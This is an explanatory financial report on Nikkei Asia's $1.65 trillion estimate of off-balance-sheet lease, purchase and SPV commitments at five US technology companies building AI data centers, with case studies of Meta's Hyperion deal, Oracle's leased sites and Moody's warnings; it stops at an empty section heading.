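# Nikkei Asia's Estimate of $1.65 Trillion in Off-Balance-Sheet AI Debt at Five US Technology Companies

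## How company accounts treat debt, leases and purchase contracts

Kohei Yamada (2026) of Nikkei Asia estimated in *Five US tech giants' hidden debts soar to $1.65tn*, published on July 21, that Alphabet (Google's owner), Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle had $1.65 trillion of "hidden debt" off their balance sheets, compared with roughly $1.35 trillion of debt on them. The hidden debt had grown eightfold in four years, as the companies leased unfinished data centers and ordered AI chips and servers that suppliers had not yet delivered.

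### The balance sheet and its notes

A balance sheet lists what a company owns (its assets) and what it owes (its liabilities) on a single day, usually the last day of a quarter. The difference belongs to the shareholders. US companies prepare balance sheets under rules from the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), a private standard-setter. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the market regulator, adds requirements for companies that sell shares to the public. FASB numbers its rules by topic in the Accounting Standards Codification (ASC), so accountants call the lease rules ASC 842.

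Many pages of notes follow the balance sheet. Some break a total into its parts, and others describe promises that the company has made but not counted in any total. A textbook chapter, *13.3 Accounting for Contingencies*, uses the chemicals company DuPont as an example. At the end of 2008, DuPont's balance sheet showed about $28.7 billion of total liabilities and, directly beneath them, a line headed "Commitments and Contingent Liabilities" with no dollar figure. The details were in Note 19, which ran to several pages and covered purchase commitments, among other things. SEC rules require a company with commitments of this kind to include this line on its balance sheet, as the audit firm KPMG explains in its handbook, *Contingencies, commitments and guarantees* (2025).

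An off-balance-sheet commitment is a contractual promise to pay in the future, which a company describes in the notes to its accounts but has not yet recorded as a liability. Such a commitment can be very large and fully binding.

The word "debt" is used loosely, even for amounts on the balance sheet. Most people use it to mean borrowings, such as bonds, notes, bank loans and commercial paper, which is short-term debt that companies sell to investors. The company has already received this money and must repay it, nearly always with interest. Total liabilities also include unpaid supplier bills, wages and taxes due, rent on buildings already in use, and deferred revenue, which is money customers have paid for services the company has yet to provide.

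*No, Big Tech Isn’t Hiding $1.65 Trillion of Debt* (Kam Leung, 2026), written for the financial-data company Finterm, found $430.0 billion of borrowings in the five companies’ filings. That was less than a third of their total liabilities of $1.35 trillion, the same figure that Nikkei gave for debt on the balance sheet.

### When a lease reaches the balance sheet

ASC 842 puts nearly every lease on the tenant's balance sheet, with a general exception for short-term leases. Deloitte's *8.4 Recognition and Measurement*, a chapter of the audit firm's lease guide, distinguishes a lease's inception, when the parties agree the terms and acquire enforceable rights and duties, from its commencement, when the landlord "makes an underlying asset available for use by a lessee". This matters for an unfinished data center because the tenant records nothing from inception until commencement.

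The reasoning is that a tenant pays to use a building and cannot use it until the landlord hands it over. EY (2024), another large audit firm, therefore dates the tenant's financial obligation from the commencement date. David Gonzales, an accounting analyst at the rating agency Moody's, made the same point about the technology companies' unrecorded leases, telling Fortune (2026) that "they have not yet received the services to trigger this liability" but that they would receive them.

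A company records a lease when it gains control of the property, even if the contract's start date and the first rent payment come later. In one of Deloitte's examples, a retailer signs a ten-year lease that legally starts on June 30, when the shop is due to open and rent falls due, but the landlord lets the retailer in on March 1 to fit out the space. For accounting purposes, the lease commences on March 1. Data center tenants also often have their own equipment to install. Sean (2026), in *Leases Not Yet Commenced*, a guide on the investment site Second Order, describes handover as the point when the building is finished, the cooling works and the power is on. That is probably the usual case, but a tenant that took control of the halls earlier to fit them out would have to record the lease earlier. A single agreement can also cover several buildings with separate commencement dates, so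 a large campus may be added to the balance sheet in stages.

Tenants closely involved in construction are an exception. Deloitte's *Chapter 15 — Disclosure* warns that a company that helps design or build an asset it will later rent may have to record that asset during construction. The company then applies the rules for selling a building and leasing it back.

On the commencement date, the tenant records a lease liability, equal to the present value of its remaining payments, and a "right-of-use asset", which represents its right to occupy the building over the term. The asset equals the liability plus the costs of arranging the lease and any rent paid in advance, minus any incentives from the landlord. In Deloitte's example of a five-year machinery lease, a liability of $65,328 plus $750 of costs minus $2,500 of incentives gives an asset of $63,578. A new lease therefore adds similar amounts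 to assets and liabilities and hardly changes shareholders' equity.

A tenant that pays a share of its sales as rent, instead of a fixed sum, leaves that rent out of its lease liability and records each payment as a cost when it arises. If the contract has no fixed rent, the liability is zero when the lease begins.

Even before a lease commences, ASC 842 requires the tenant to disclose information about it if it creates significant rights and obligations. This includes any role the tenant has in designing or building the asset. In a typical disclosure, quoted by Fortune, Alphabet's filing for the third quarter of 2025 reported $42.6 billion of future payments on leases, mostly for data centers, that had not yet commenced. Companies report this figure in different places. According to Sean, Microsoft and Alphabet put it beneath the table of payments on leases they have already recorded, Meta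 and Amazon include it with their other contractual commitments, and Oracle calls it "additional lease commitments". In each case the figure is undiscounted, meaning it is the sum of all the payments, regardless of when they are due.

### A 15-year lease from signature to balance sheet

Suppose a company signs a lease on January 1, 2027 for a data center that a developer has not yet built. The rent is $100 million a year for 15 years, payable at the end of each year, and the developer hands over the building on January 1, 2029. The payments add up to $1.5 billion.

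For the first two years that $1.5 billion appears only in the notes. The company owes no rent and records no liability. At handover it works out what the 15 payments are worth on that day, using a discount rate of, say, 5% a year. A payment due in *n* years is worth $100 million divided by 1.05 to the power *n*. The first is worth $95.2 million and the fifteenth only $48.1 million. Added together:

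$100 million × (1 − 1.05⁻¹⁵) ÷ 0.05 = about $1,038 million

The company records a liability of about $1.04 billion and, if there are no extra costs or incentives, an asset of the same size. Each year, the liability grows by 5% interest and shrinks by the $100 million payment. In 2029, interest adds $51.9 million, and the year ends with about $990 million outstanding.

| Date | Uncommenced lease in the notes | Lease liability on the balance sheet |
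|---|---|---|
| January 1, 2027 (signature) | $1.5 billion | none |
| December 31, 2028 (construction ends) | $1.5 billion | none |
| January 1, 2029 (handover) | none | $1.04 billion |
| December 31, 2029 (first payment made) | none | $990 million |
| December 31, 2033 (fifth payment made) | none | $772 million |
| December 31, 2043 (last payment made) | none | none |

At handover, the company removes $1.5 billion from one part of its accounts and records $1.04 billion in another. The $462 million difference reflects discounting for the time until payments are due, and the company still has to pay it. The difference was larger at signing because the first payment was then three years away. Discounted at 5%, the full commitment was worth about $941 million that day.

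The size of the liability depends on the interest rate used to calculate it. According to Deloitte, the tenant must use the rate built into the lease if it can readily work that out, and otherwise its own incremental borrowing rate, which is roughly what a lender would charge it for a comparable loan. The same rent produces a liability of $1.19 billion at 3% and $911 million at 7%. A company with weak credit, which pays more to borrow, therefore records a smaller liability than a strong one for an identical lease.

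### Purchase contracts

A company that signs a contract to buy servers records neither an asset nor a liability until the supplier delivers them or the company pays. Accountants call a contract "executory" when one or both sides still have something to do under it. International rules work in much the same way, according to eCampusOntario's textbook chapter *12.6 Commitments and Guarantees*.

When the servers arrive, the buyer records them as equipment and the unpaid bill as a liability, which it may settle within weeks. If the buyer pays on delivery, the purchase adds little or nothing to its liabilities. A lease, by contrast, becomes a liability that lasts for years. According to Leung, a purchase commitment can become equipment, inventory, an operating expense, a supplier bill or a cash payment. It becomes borrowing only if the company borrows to pay for it.

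Deloitte's *2.2 Scope*, part of the firm's guide to contingencies, uses an example to show why signing a contract does not by itself create a liability. A glassmaker hires a vendor to build an inventory system over 18 months for $1.5 million. Partway through, the glassmaker sees that the system will not do what it needs and sends a notice of breach, and the vendor stops work. The glassmaker pays for the work done up to that day and concludes that it does not owe the rest. If the vendor disputes the termination, the glassmaker must consider separately whether it faces a loss. Once a supplier has performed, however, the buyer must record the full amount due under the contract, even if it believes the supplier would settle for less.

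Companies must still honor their purchase commitments. A firm purchase commitment, as Deloitte defines it, fixes the price and timing and carries a penalty for backing out that is large enough to make performance probable. Under a take-or-pay contract, which is common for energy, the buyer must make minimum payments whether or not it takes delivery.

The disclosure rules for purchases are less complete than those for leases. KPMG describes a requirement for certain "unconditional purchase obligations", which are promises to pay fixed or minimum amounts for goods or services. The buyer must disclose the nature and term of the obligation, the total fixed amount and, where it can determine them, the amounts for each of the next five years. But the requirement covers only contracts that have more than a year left, that the buyer cannot easily cancel, and that the parties negotiated as part of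 financing the facilities that will supply the goods, so it may not cover an ordinary order for chips.

The SEC's rules are broader and require a listed company to describe commitments that are reasonably likely to have a material effect on its cash needs, whether or not they are on the balance sheet. This description appears in the part of the annual report where managers discuss the company's finances. KPMG notes that a company can properly give two different totals for its purchase obligations because the two sets of rules differ.

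Companies also report purchase commitments differently. Sean (2026), in *Purchase Commitments, Explained*, compared their filings for September 30, 2026. Where a price or volume can vary, Alphabet counts the maximum under the contract, while Meta and Amazon count the minimum. Amazon leaves out ordinary open orders that it can generally cancel. Microsoft's quarterly filing gave no total for purchase commitments. Because of these differences, adding the companies' figures together could give a total that is too high or too low.

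A buyer also doesn't have to discount the amounts to present value. FASB encourages but does not require companies to show how much of the total is interest. In one of KPMG's examples, a 27-year contract to buy half the output of an ammonia plant has $150 million of required payments left, with a present value of $85 million.

When prices fall between order and delivery, the buyer must record the loss on a firm order if the goods are inventory, meaning stock for resale or for use in making products. Most other purchases have no such rule, and Deloitte concludes from comments by SEC staff that recording the loss early is generally inappropriate. If a company ordered AI servers for its own data centers and their market price then halved, it would very likely record no loss until they arrived. The treatment of leases that have not yet commenced is less clear. FASB has said that a tenant facing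 a loss on such a lease should apply the rules on contingencies, under which a company records a loss once it is probable and can be estimated. Deloitte advises companies to consult their accountants because it is uncertain exactly when those rules apply.

### Special purpose vehicles

A technology company may also arrange for a special purpose vehicle (SPV) to borrow. An SPV is a separate legal entity set up to raise money and own an asset, such as a data center that it then rents to the company. Investors financed Meta's data center in Louisiana through an SPV. Accounting rules determine whether the company must consolidate the SPV, which means adding the SPV's assets and borrowings to its own as if the two were one business.

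A company normally consolidates an ordinary subsidiary if it owns a majority of the votes. Votes are a poor guide to who controls an SPV, which may have little equity and few decisions for shareholders to make, so FASB has a second test for what it calls a variable interest entity. According to Deloitte's *Consolidation* (2024), an entity falls under this test if it has too little equity at risk, if its equity investors lack real control, or if its voting rights are out of proportion to the investors' stakes and it acts almost entirely for an investor with few votes. Deloitte's *Appendix E — Industry-Specific Guidance* explains that entities that turn pools of loans into securities generally qualify because they have little or no true equity. An SPV that finances a building almost wholly with bonds may well qualify for the same reason.

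A company must consolidate such an entity if the company both has the power to direct the activities that most affect the entity's economic performance and stands to bear losses or receive benefits that could be significant to the entity. FASB calls this party the primary beneficiary and says that it need not be a shareholder. It can be a lender or a guarantor, for example.

Under the rules in force before 2009, a company had to consolidate an entity if it bore most of the entity's expected losses or stood to receive most of its expected returns. As PwC explains, FASB then moved to a definition of control that requires both power and exposure. A company can now carry much of the risk in an SPV and still leave the SPV off its balance sheet, provided that somebody else makes the important decisions. According to BDO's *Control and Consolidation (Applying ASC 810)*, there may be no primary beneficiary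 at all, in which case nobody consolidates the entity under this test.

In the 15-year lease example, the developer could be an SPV with $900 million of bonds and $100 million of equity from an investment fund. The tenant must consolidate the SPV if it has significant exposure to the SPV's results and controls the decisions that matter most. Those might be how to run the building, whom to lease it to next and when to sell it. If it consolidates, the $900 million counts as the tenant's own borrowing as soon as the SPV raises it, before the building is finished. The lease disappears from the combined accounts because a company cannot owe rent to itself. If the fund controls those decisions, the tenant reports none of the bonds. It discloses the $1.5 billion of rent in its notes until handover, then reports a $1.04 billion lease liability.

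The building and the rent are the same whether or not a company consolidates the special-purpose vehicle (SPV). That decision depends largely on a judgment about which of the SPV's activities matter most. The company makes this judgment first, and its auditors check it. A company that has an interest in an SPV of this kind but does not consolidate it must still make specific disclosures about it.

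### Residual value guarantees and backstops

Lenders to an SPV worry about what happens when the tenant leaves. In a lease, a residual value guarantee is the tenant's promise to pay the landlord the difference if the asset is worth less than a set amount when the lease ends.

According to Deloitte, a tenant that guarantees a building's value includes in its lease liability only the part of the guarantee it will probably have to pay. Suppose a tenant guarantees that a data center will be worth $800 million at the end of the lease. If it expects the building to be worth at least that much, it adds nothing. If it comes to expect $700 million, it adds the $100 million shortfall, discounted to present value. The notes to the accounts must disclose that the guarantee exists and its terms, and Deloitte gives the full guaranteed amount as an example of what a company might disclose there. The weakness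 of this method is that the recorded figure depends on the tenant's own forecast of what a used data center will sell for years from now.

A backstop is a promise to take over another company's payments, such as its data-center rent, if that company defaults. A large technology company might give one so that a smaller firm with weaker credit can rent a building. Accountants would generally treat it as a performance guarantee, which KPMG defines as a contract that requires the guarantor to pay if another entity fails to perform under an agreement.

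A guarantor usually records a liability from the first day. One part covers its obligation to stand ready to pay, measured at fair value at the outset, and the other covers the loss it may actually suffer. Neither is normally close to the full amount guaranteed. A company that backstopped all $1.5 billion of rent in the example might initially record only a small fraction of that if the tenant looked creditworthy.

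The amount can grow when the other company gets into financial trouble. In an example that KPMG reproduces from FASB, a manufacturer has guaranteed the bonds of a local shipping center, with $55 million outstanding. The center loses two customers that brought in 35% of its revenue, and payments of $6 million fall due over the following year. The manufacturer must disclose in its notes that it may have to cover at least part of that $6 million, and possibly more over the life of the bonds. Its reported liability is an estimate that depends on whether the center finds new customers.

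## Why technology companies moved to leased and outside-financed data centers, 2022 to 2025

Before the AI boom, the largest cloud companies mostly owned their data centers and paid for them with cash from their own businesses, with plenty left over for shareholders. Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle bought back a record $48 billion of their own shares in the last quarter of 2021, according to *“消失”的万亿债务* (roughly, "The 'Vanished' Trillion-Dollar Debt"), a 2026 article on the Chinese business site Huxiu. In the last quarter of 2025 they bought back $12.9 billion, and Amazon had bought back none since mid-2022. The companies were keeping the money to build data centers, but their plans had grown beyond what they could comfortably pay for themselves.

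### Spending outgrows cash flow

Most of the cost of an AI data center is the equipment inside it. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) breaks down the cost of a 200-megawatt campus, which draws as much electricity as 150,000 to 200,000 American homes. The buildings cost about $2.2 billion, the power connections another $0.4 billion, and the chips, networking and other equipment $5.6 billion. Many older data centers are poorly suited to this equipment. A rack of conventional servers draws 5 to 10 kilowatts and can use air cooling, but a rack of AI chips can draw 80 to 120 kilowatts or more and increasingly needs liquid cooling.

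Meta's unpaid bills give some idea of how fast spending rose. Meta owed $3.3 billion for property and equipment at the end of 2022, $4.1 billion in 2023, $7.1 billion in 2024 and $9.3 billion in 2025, according to edgar.tools, a site that compiles company filings. These bills are a small part of what Meta spends. Meta (2026) reported paying $12.9 billion for property and equipment in the first quarter of 2025 and $19.0 billion in the first quarter of 2026. With its 2025 results, Meta forecast capital spending of $115 billion to $135 billion for 2026.

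The companies turned first to the bond market. The five sold about $121 billion of bonds in 2025, compared with $40 billion in 2020, according to Gerut's *Google, Meta and the AI 'hyperscalers' are on a $1 trillion borrowing binge* (2026). Oracle sold $25.8 billion of that. Alphabet's long-term debt rose from $10.9 billion to $46.5 billion in one year. On October 30, Meta sold $30 billion of bonds after investors placed record orders. It was the largest corporate offering of the year to that point, according to Bloomberg's *Meta Sells $30 Billion of Bonds as AI Frenzy Fuels Record Orders* (2025). Meta was new to this kind of borrowing. Figures on edgar.tools show no cash interest payments by the company in 2022 and $696 million in 2025.

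Bonds and cash flow together were not enough to pay for the data centers. The investment bank Morgan Stanley estimated that hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest data centers, would need about $2.9 trillion of investment from 2025 through 2028. Van Nieuwerburgh reports that the bank expected more than half to come from outside capital, including about $800 billion from private credit (loans from investment funds and insurers).

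Much of this outside money went into buildings for the technology companies to rent. Lenders like tenants with strong credit ratings and long contracts, and most of the five have some of the best ratings of any company. The technology companies generally bought most of the chips with their own money, while developers and funds paid for buildings and power connections, often borrowing 70% to 80% of the cost. The five companies' total lease commitments doubled in 2025 to $969 billion, according to Moody's figures in IFR's *Moody's opinion threatens to derail off-balance-sheet data centre deals* (2026). More than two-thirds of that was not yet on their balance sheets.

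### Meta's Hyperion data center

Meta had already begun building its Hyperion campus in Richland Parish, Louisiana, when it brought in outside owners. The campus has a planned capacity of 2.064 gigawatts, according to S&P Global Ratings' *Understanding Our 'A+' Rating For Meta & Blue Owl Data Center Megaproject*. That is ten times the size of Van Nieuwerburgh's example.

On October 21, 2025, Meta (2025) announced a joint venture with funds managed by Blue Owl Capital, a private credit firm. Blue Owl's funds took 80% and Meta kept 20%. They agreed to pay their shares of about $27 billion in development costs. The listed costs include the buildings and the long-lived power, cooling and network connections, but not chips. Meta contributed land and unfinished construction, Blue Owl's funds contributed about $7 billion in cash, and the venture paid about $3 billion to Meta.

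An SPV called Beignet Investor borrowed $27.3 billion. Its bonds pay 6.58% a year and mature in 2049. Pimco, a large bond manager, committed $18 billion, according to a column in the Macau Daily Times. The asset manager BlackRock bought more than $3 billion, according to Fortune (2025).

IFR describes Beignet as an SPV that Meta and Blue Owl own jointly, but the Macau Daily Times column describes it as the holder of the majority stake in the venture, which would put it on Blue Owl's side of the venture. The second description better fits Meta's announcement that the bonds will fund part of the capital Blue Owl is raising.

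The borrowing is also larger than Blue Owl's 80% share of the development costs, about $21.6 billion. Interest probably explains much of the difference, since it amounts to about $1.8 billion a year on the full sum and the leases do not begin until 2029. Van Nieuwerburgh puts the project at about 90% debt, based on $27 billion of borrowing and a total value of $30 billion. Meta's own borrowings at the end of 2025 were 25% on a comparable measure that uses the book value of its equity.

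#### The leases

Meta will rent the whole campus. The initial lease on each building lasts four years, and Meta can renew it for up to 20 years in total. In its 2026 filing, Meta put the rent for the initial leases at about $12.31 billion, or roughly $3.1 billion a year. If the rent stayed level for 20 years, the total would be about $62 billion.

Only the $12.31 billion counts as a lease commitment for now. US rules do not require a tenant to include later terms until it is "reasonably certain" to renew, and IFR notes that this may not happen until shortly before the renewal.

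Four years of rent would not repay $27.3 billion of bonds with interest, so the lenders needed another promise from Meta. They also wanted protection during construction. According to *Study*, by the investment blogger findvalue23, Meta must cover costs above 105% of the budget, and if the buildings are late, it must start paying rent anyway and receive credits later.

#### Leaving early

At the end of each four-year term, Meta can give up one or more of the buildings. In exchange, it gave the venture a residual value guarantee for the first 16 years of operations. If Meta leaves and certain other conditions are met, it must pay any shortfall between the property's value at that time and a guaranteed minimum. The minimums for all the buildings total about $28 billion at first and fall over time.

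If the minimum had fallen to, say, $24 billion by 2033 and the whole campus was then worth $18 billion, leaving would cost Meta $6 billion. Meta would be most likely to leave if it needed less computing power than it expected. Other technology companies might well be in the same position, so the campus could be hard to sell or rent just when Meta's guarantee came due.

*The coming debt deluge?*, an article in the investment newsletter MBI Deep Dives, compares Meta's data center arrangement to a synthetic lease, in which a tenant gets the accounting treatment of a short lease but takes on most of the risks of ownership. The newsletter guessed that Meta had guaranteed 80% to 90% of the campus's cost. The later figure for the guarantee, $28 billion, is slightly more than the campus's whole development budget.

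Meta's guarantee set off a bidding war among lenders, according to Bloomberg's *Meta's Backstop Is Linchpin for $26 Billion AI Data-Center Deal* (2025). S&P Global Ratings gave the bonds an A+, one notch below its rating for Meta. The Information, a technology news site, reported that S&P's analysts thought the project was fairly risky on its own and that Meta's backing reduced the risk.

#### What Meta reports

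Meta has recorded no liability for the guarantee because it does not think a payment is probable. It disclosed a maximum possible loss of $45.99 billion as of March 31, 2026. That figure combines the $28 billion guarantee, the $12.31 billion of rent, Meta's $2.37 billion stake and the money it still has to invest.

The $45.99 billion is a ceiling. If Meta left when the campus was worth more than the guaranteed minimum, it would owe neither the later rents nor the guarantee. S&P expected this to be the likely outcome of an exit, because an outside appraisal valued the campus well above the guarantee. Van Nieuwerburgh argues that Meta's reported debt is too low because it leaves out both obligations, but he slightly overstates the case when he says one of the two "is certain to materialize".

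Meta also leaves Beignet's bonds off its balance sheet. Meta says the venture's most important decisions are about finding new tenants or selling the buildings, and that it does not control them. Its auditor, EY, accepted this but called the judgment "especially challenging" to audit, according to IFR's *Hyperion irony* (2026).

### What the arrangement cost Meta

Meta could have borrowed the money itself at a lower rate. City AM's *Big Tech buries billions in AI debt as bubble fears mount* reported that keeping the borrowing off its balance sheet would cost Meta roughly $6.5 billion extra. It did not explain the figure, but findvalue23 reached the same one with a short calculation. Meta's bonds due in 2053 cost it 5.44% a year, about one percentage point less than Beignet's 6.58%:

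1% × $27 billion × 24 years = about $6.5 billion

The two rates actually differ by 1.14 points, which would raise the total to about $7.4 billion. But the calculation also assumes that Beignet owes the full $27 billion until 2049, and bonds that depend on rent often repay some of the principal before maturity. If Beignet paid only interest until mid-2029 and then made equal annual payments for 20 years, the extra cost would be about $4.4 billion with a one-point difference and $5.0 billion with a 1.14-point difference. Van Nieuwerburgh's estimate is "over $5 billion". All of these figures add up payments over more than two decades without discounting them, so the cost in today's money is lower.

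Besides interest, the expenses include the return that Blue Owl's investors expect on their 80% stake. That return has to come from Meta's rent or the value of the campus. But those investors put up money that Meta would otherwise have had to find, and they could lose it.

Meta may have paid too much for the financing. The bonds rose by about 10% when trading began, so investors would probably have accepted a lower rate. IFR's columnist wrote that Meta "paid above its curve" and did not seem to have enough debt to need the arrangement.

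In return, Meta kept $27.3 billion off its balance sheet. Its own long-term debt was $58.7 billion at the end of 2025, so consolidating Beignet would have increased its reported borrowings by nearly half. Van Nieuwerburgh thinks the main benefit was to Meta's share price. Investors value Meta like a software company, and they usually pay less for companies that own a lot of expensive infrastructure. He argues, without giving a figure, that protecting this valuation was worth far more than the extra interest. The argument depends on investors paying more attention to the balance sheet than to the notes, where Meta disclosed the leases and the guarantee.

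Meta also got the right to leave after four years. That right has some value even with the guarantee.

### Developers and Oracle's sites for OpenAI

Oracle used a simpler arrangement for some of the data centers it planned for OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. A developer owns the buildings and borrows to construct them, Oracle rents them, and OpenAI pays Oracle for computing power.

Clifford Chance's *The Data Center Lease is the Bond* (2026), a briefing by a law firm that worked on both Hyperion and an Oracle campus in Michigan, describes the usual financing. A bank or private credit fund lends the developer money for construction. Once the site is operating, the developer sells long-term bonds to repay that loan. The tenant's rent pays the bondholders, who therefore rely mostly on the tenant's ability to pay.

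Lenders give little weight to renewals that a tenant might refuse, so the lease's first term should be long enough to repay most or all of the debt. Clifford Chance gives 15 years as a common length. The tenant should have no right to leave because it no longer wants the space. The tenant should also pay for taxes, insurance and maintenance, and its parent company should guarantee the rent.

A tenant with a lease like this has much less freedom than Meta has at Hyperion. Its future rent is also easier to see, because its notes show all 15 years, while Meta's notes show four years of rent and a separate guarantee.

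In October 2025, banks led by JPMorgan and MUFG prepared $38 billion of loans for two Oracle sites, according to findvalue23. About $23.25 billion was for Texas and $14.75 billion for Wisconsin. Vantage Data Centers, the developer, would borrow the money and build both sites. It would pay only interest during construction and begin repaying the loans once they opened. The banks were still negotiating in late November, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI partners amass $100bn debt pile to fund its ambitions* (2025), which carried a Financial Times analysis.

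The Michigan campus has a similar financing structure. Related Digital, a developer, and the investment firm Blackstone set up a company to own the site and borrow $14 billion, according to the rating agency KBRA (2026). An Oracle subsidiary has leased all four buildings, and Oracle guarantees the rent.

| Site | Who owns it | Who borrows | Who rents it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperion, Louisiana | Joint venture of Blue Owl's funds (80%) and Meta (20%) | Beignet Investor, $27.3 billion | Meta |
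| Texas and Wisconsin | Vantage Data Centers | Vantage, $38 billion | Oracle |
| Washtenaw County, Michigan | Company set up by Related Digital and Blackstone | The same company, $14 billion | Oracle |

OpenAI benefits because it has no public credit rating and could not have raised this much money on its own. Van Nieuwerburgh describes companies in its position as renting the creditworthiness of the hyperscalers. A senior OpenAI executive said the strategy had been to "leverage other people's balance sheets". The Financial Times found that SoftBank, Oracle and the cloud company CoreWeave had borrowed at least $30 billion to invest in OpenAI or help build its data centers. Blue Owl and developers such as Crusoe were relying on deals with OpenAI to pay the interest and principal on about $28 billion more.

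Oracle takes on a good deal of risk by leasing buildings from a developer and selling the computing power to OpenAI. If OpenAI bought less than it had promised, Oracle would still owe the rent. In return, Oracle can pay later. According to the investor Tunguz, it has described several ways to limit its spending, including having customers bring their own chips, renting chips from suppliers, buying equipment late in construction, and paying nothing for data centers until they are operational. The last is possible when a developer carries the construction costs.

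### The Financial Times count

By the end of 2025, Meta, Oracle, CoreWeave and Elon Musk's xAI had moved more than $120 billion of data-center spending into special-purpose vehicles (SPVs), according to a Financial Times analysis that Catenaa's *Tech Companies Moved Over $120Bn Data Centre Debt Off Books* (2025) reported on December 24. Pimco, BlackRock, Apollo, Blue Owl and banks including JPMorgan had supplied the money.

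The Financial Times counted equity as well as debt, although Catenaa's headline calls the whole amount debt. The difference matters for xAI, which had announced a $20 billion package for a special-purpose vehicle that would buy Nvidia chips and rent them to xAI for five years. About $7.5 billion of that was equity, according to findvalue23, including as much as $2 billion from Nvidia.

EnterpriseAM's *How off-balance-sheet financing is masking the true cost of the AI boom* put Oracle's share of the total at about two-thirds, which looks a little high. Hyperion had raised nearly $30 billion in debt and equity, and xAI's package was worth $20 billion. If the total was close to $120 billion, that would leave about $70 billion for Oracle and CoreWeave together, or less than three-fifths of the total.

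The Financial Times counted money that investors had put into SPVs, while Nikkei's later estimate of $1.65 trillion counted what the technology companies had promised to pay. Adding the two figures would count some money twice, because Meta's rent for Hyperion will repay Beignet's bonds. The Financial Times also included two companies that Nikkei did not and left out Alphabet, Microsoft and Amazon.

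### Why the companies chose outside money

Meta said it financed Hyperion through a partnership because this offered "speed and flexibility". The heads of Blue Owl likewise emphasized that they could provide a lot of money for a project that Meta wanted to build quickly. Speed is a good reason to rent from a developer that already has a site, because securing a large power connection can take several years. It is a less convincing reason for Hyperion, where Meta had the land, had started construction and continued to manage it. The Information reported that arranging the financing took a year and that Meta had a private letter from the SEC to help it.

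Flexibility better explains the move to leasing. Data-center leases used to start at 10 to 15 years, but some are now as short as four. IFR attributes this to worries that chips will quickly become obsolete and to doubts about whether AI will be profitable. The Hyperion venture does not include the chips, so Meta would have to replace them in any case. A tenant's concern is that a building designed for today's chips may have the wrong power supply or cooling for the next ones.

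Lenders do not want that risk either. Finance researcher Advait Arun pointed out in PREA Quarterly's *Data center financing* (2026) that loans on data centers can last 15 to 30 years, while companies write off their chips over five or six. A short lease gives the tenant flexibility, but someone still has to repay the longer loan. At Hyperion, Meta's guarantee put much of that risk back on Meta. Arun said investors treated the bonds almost as if Meta had issued them.

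Critics think the companies chose these arrangements mainly for the accounting. "Why else would they be doing these things?" a technology analyst at a large bank asked IFR, adding that the companies "simply want to get the cost" off their balance sheets. Before closing its deal, Meta consulted Moody's and S&P to make sure it would not hurt its credit rating, according to the Macau Daily Times column. Van Nieuwerburgh calls the deal "regulatory arbitrage", meaning that Meta arranged it to get better treatment under the rules than its economic position would suggest.

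The analyst also said the companies needed outside money because they were spending more cash than they brought in, but this was not true of Meta in at least the first quarter of 2026, when it generated $32.2 billion from operations and spent $19.0 billion on property and equipment. Matt Britzman, an analyst at the investment firm Hargreaves Lansdown, told City AM that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together would generate nearly $700 billion in 2026 and spend a little over $600 billion. He thought off-balance-sheet deals were small compared with those cash flows, and that companies announcing such large budgets could hardly be trying to hide their plans.

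Bankers also say the companies expected to need so much money that they wanted more than one source. One banker in San Francisco told IFR that Hyperion and Alphabet's recent bond sales were about "building optionality to scale up their financing". Banks have an interest in promoting complex deals because they earn higher fees on them.

Meta raised about $60 billion for data centers in October 2025, half through Hyperion and half by selling its own bonds, according to Bloomberg's *Meta, xAI Spread Risks of AI Splurge With Off-Balance-Sheet Debt* (2025). Investors placed record orders for those bonds nine days after Meta announced Hyperion, so Meta probably could have borrowed more in its own name. It probably accepted Hyperion's higher interest rate for some combination of the accounting treatment, the right to leave the lease and a second source of funds. Borrowing the full cost of new data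 centers directly would have been much harder for Oracle, which already carried far more debt for its size than Meta and had a credit rating two notches above junk.

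## Warnings from rating agencies and central banks, February to June 2026

Five months before Nikkei published its estimate, the rating agency Moody's published *Hyperscalers' reported AI-related lease commitments may understate economic risk* (2026). Using company filings, Moody's accounting analysts David Gonzales and Alastair Drake found that the same five companies had $662 billion in leases that had not yet begun at the end of 2025. Central banks and international regulators also wrote about AI financing in the first half of 2026, but they focused mainly on who was lending the money.

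### Moody's count of uncommenced leases

The five companies had $71 billion of uncommenced leases at the end of 2022, $152 billion a year later and $231 billion at the end of 2024. The amount then nearly tripled in 2025. Leases already in use grew much more slowly that year, from $234 billion to $307 billion.

Fortune described the combined $969 billion as commitments for unbuilt data centers. That can't be right for the $307 billion, which covers property the companies were already using. Moody's wrote only that the leases include data centers, and some are probably for warehouses, shops and offices, particularly at Amazon.

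Oracle had more than a third of the uncommenced leases. According to Gerut, it had disclosed over $248 billion of them, twice its borrowings of about $124 billion. It also had the weakest credit of the five. Moody's rated it Baa2 with a negative outlook, meaning a downgrade was more likely than an upgrade. Microsoft had the top rating, Aaa. The February analysis did not change any company's rating.

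#### Adjusted debt

Moody's compared the $662 billion in uncommenced leases with the companies' "adjusted debt", its own measure of what a company owes. Adjusted debt includes borrowings, leases that have already commenced, and the recorded value of some guarantees if it is large enough to matter. The uncommenced leases equaled 113% of adjusted debt, which implies adjusted debt of about $586 billion. Gerut put the debt on the five balance sheets at roughly $420 billion, so commenced leases probably explain most of the difference.

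Moody's will add uncommenced leases to adjusted debt as landlords hand over the buildings, but the increase will be less than 113%. The $662 billion is undiscounted, and Moody's will add only the discounted amount, as an endnote to the analysis points out. In the earlier example of a 15-year lease, payments of $1.5 billion became a liability of $1.04 billion at handover, or 69% of the total. At that ratio, the $662 billion would become about $460 billion, or 78% of adjusted debt. Discounting would reduce the payments on shorter leases by a smaller percentage.

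Even the lower figure is a large increase. For comparison, S&P Global's *Credit Risks of The Current AI Data Center Infrastructure Investment Boom* (2026) put hyperscalers' capital spending on data centers at $625 billion for all of 2026. Gonzales and Drake expected higher earnings to offset some of the added debt, though they thought the growth and profitability of the AI market were very uncertain. They also noted that a company short of cash can sell or borrow against a data center it owns, but not one it leases.

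#### Why Moody's did not call this evasion

Gonzales told Fortune that the companies had not "avoided a liability through structuring". Any tenant that signs a lease on an unfinished building must account for it this way, whatever its motives. The companies had also published the amounts, so Moody's could add them up.

His remark was about the $662 billion. Gonzales and Drake had more doubts about some of the newer leases, where the amount in the notes could itself be too low.

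### Short leases and guarantees

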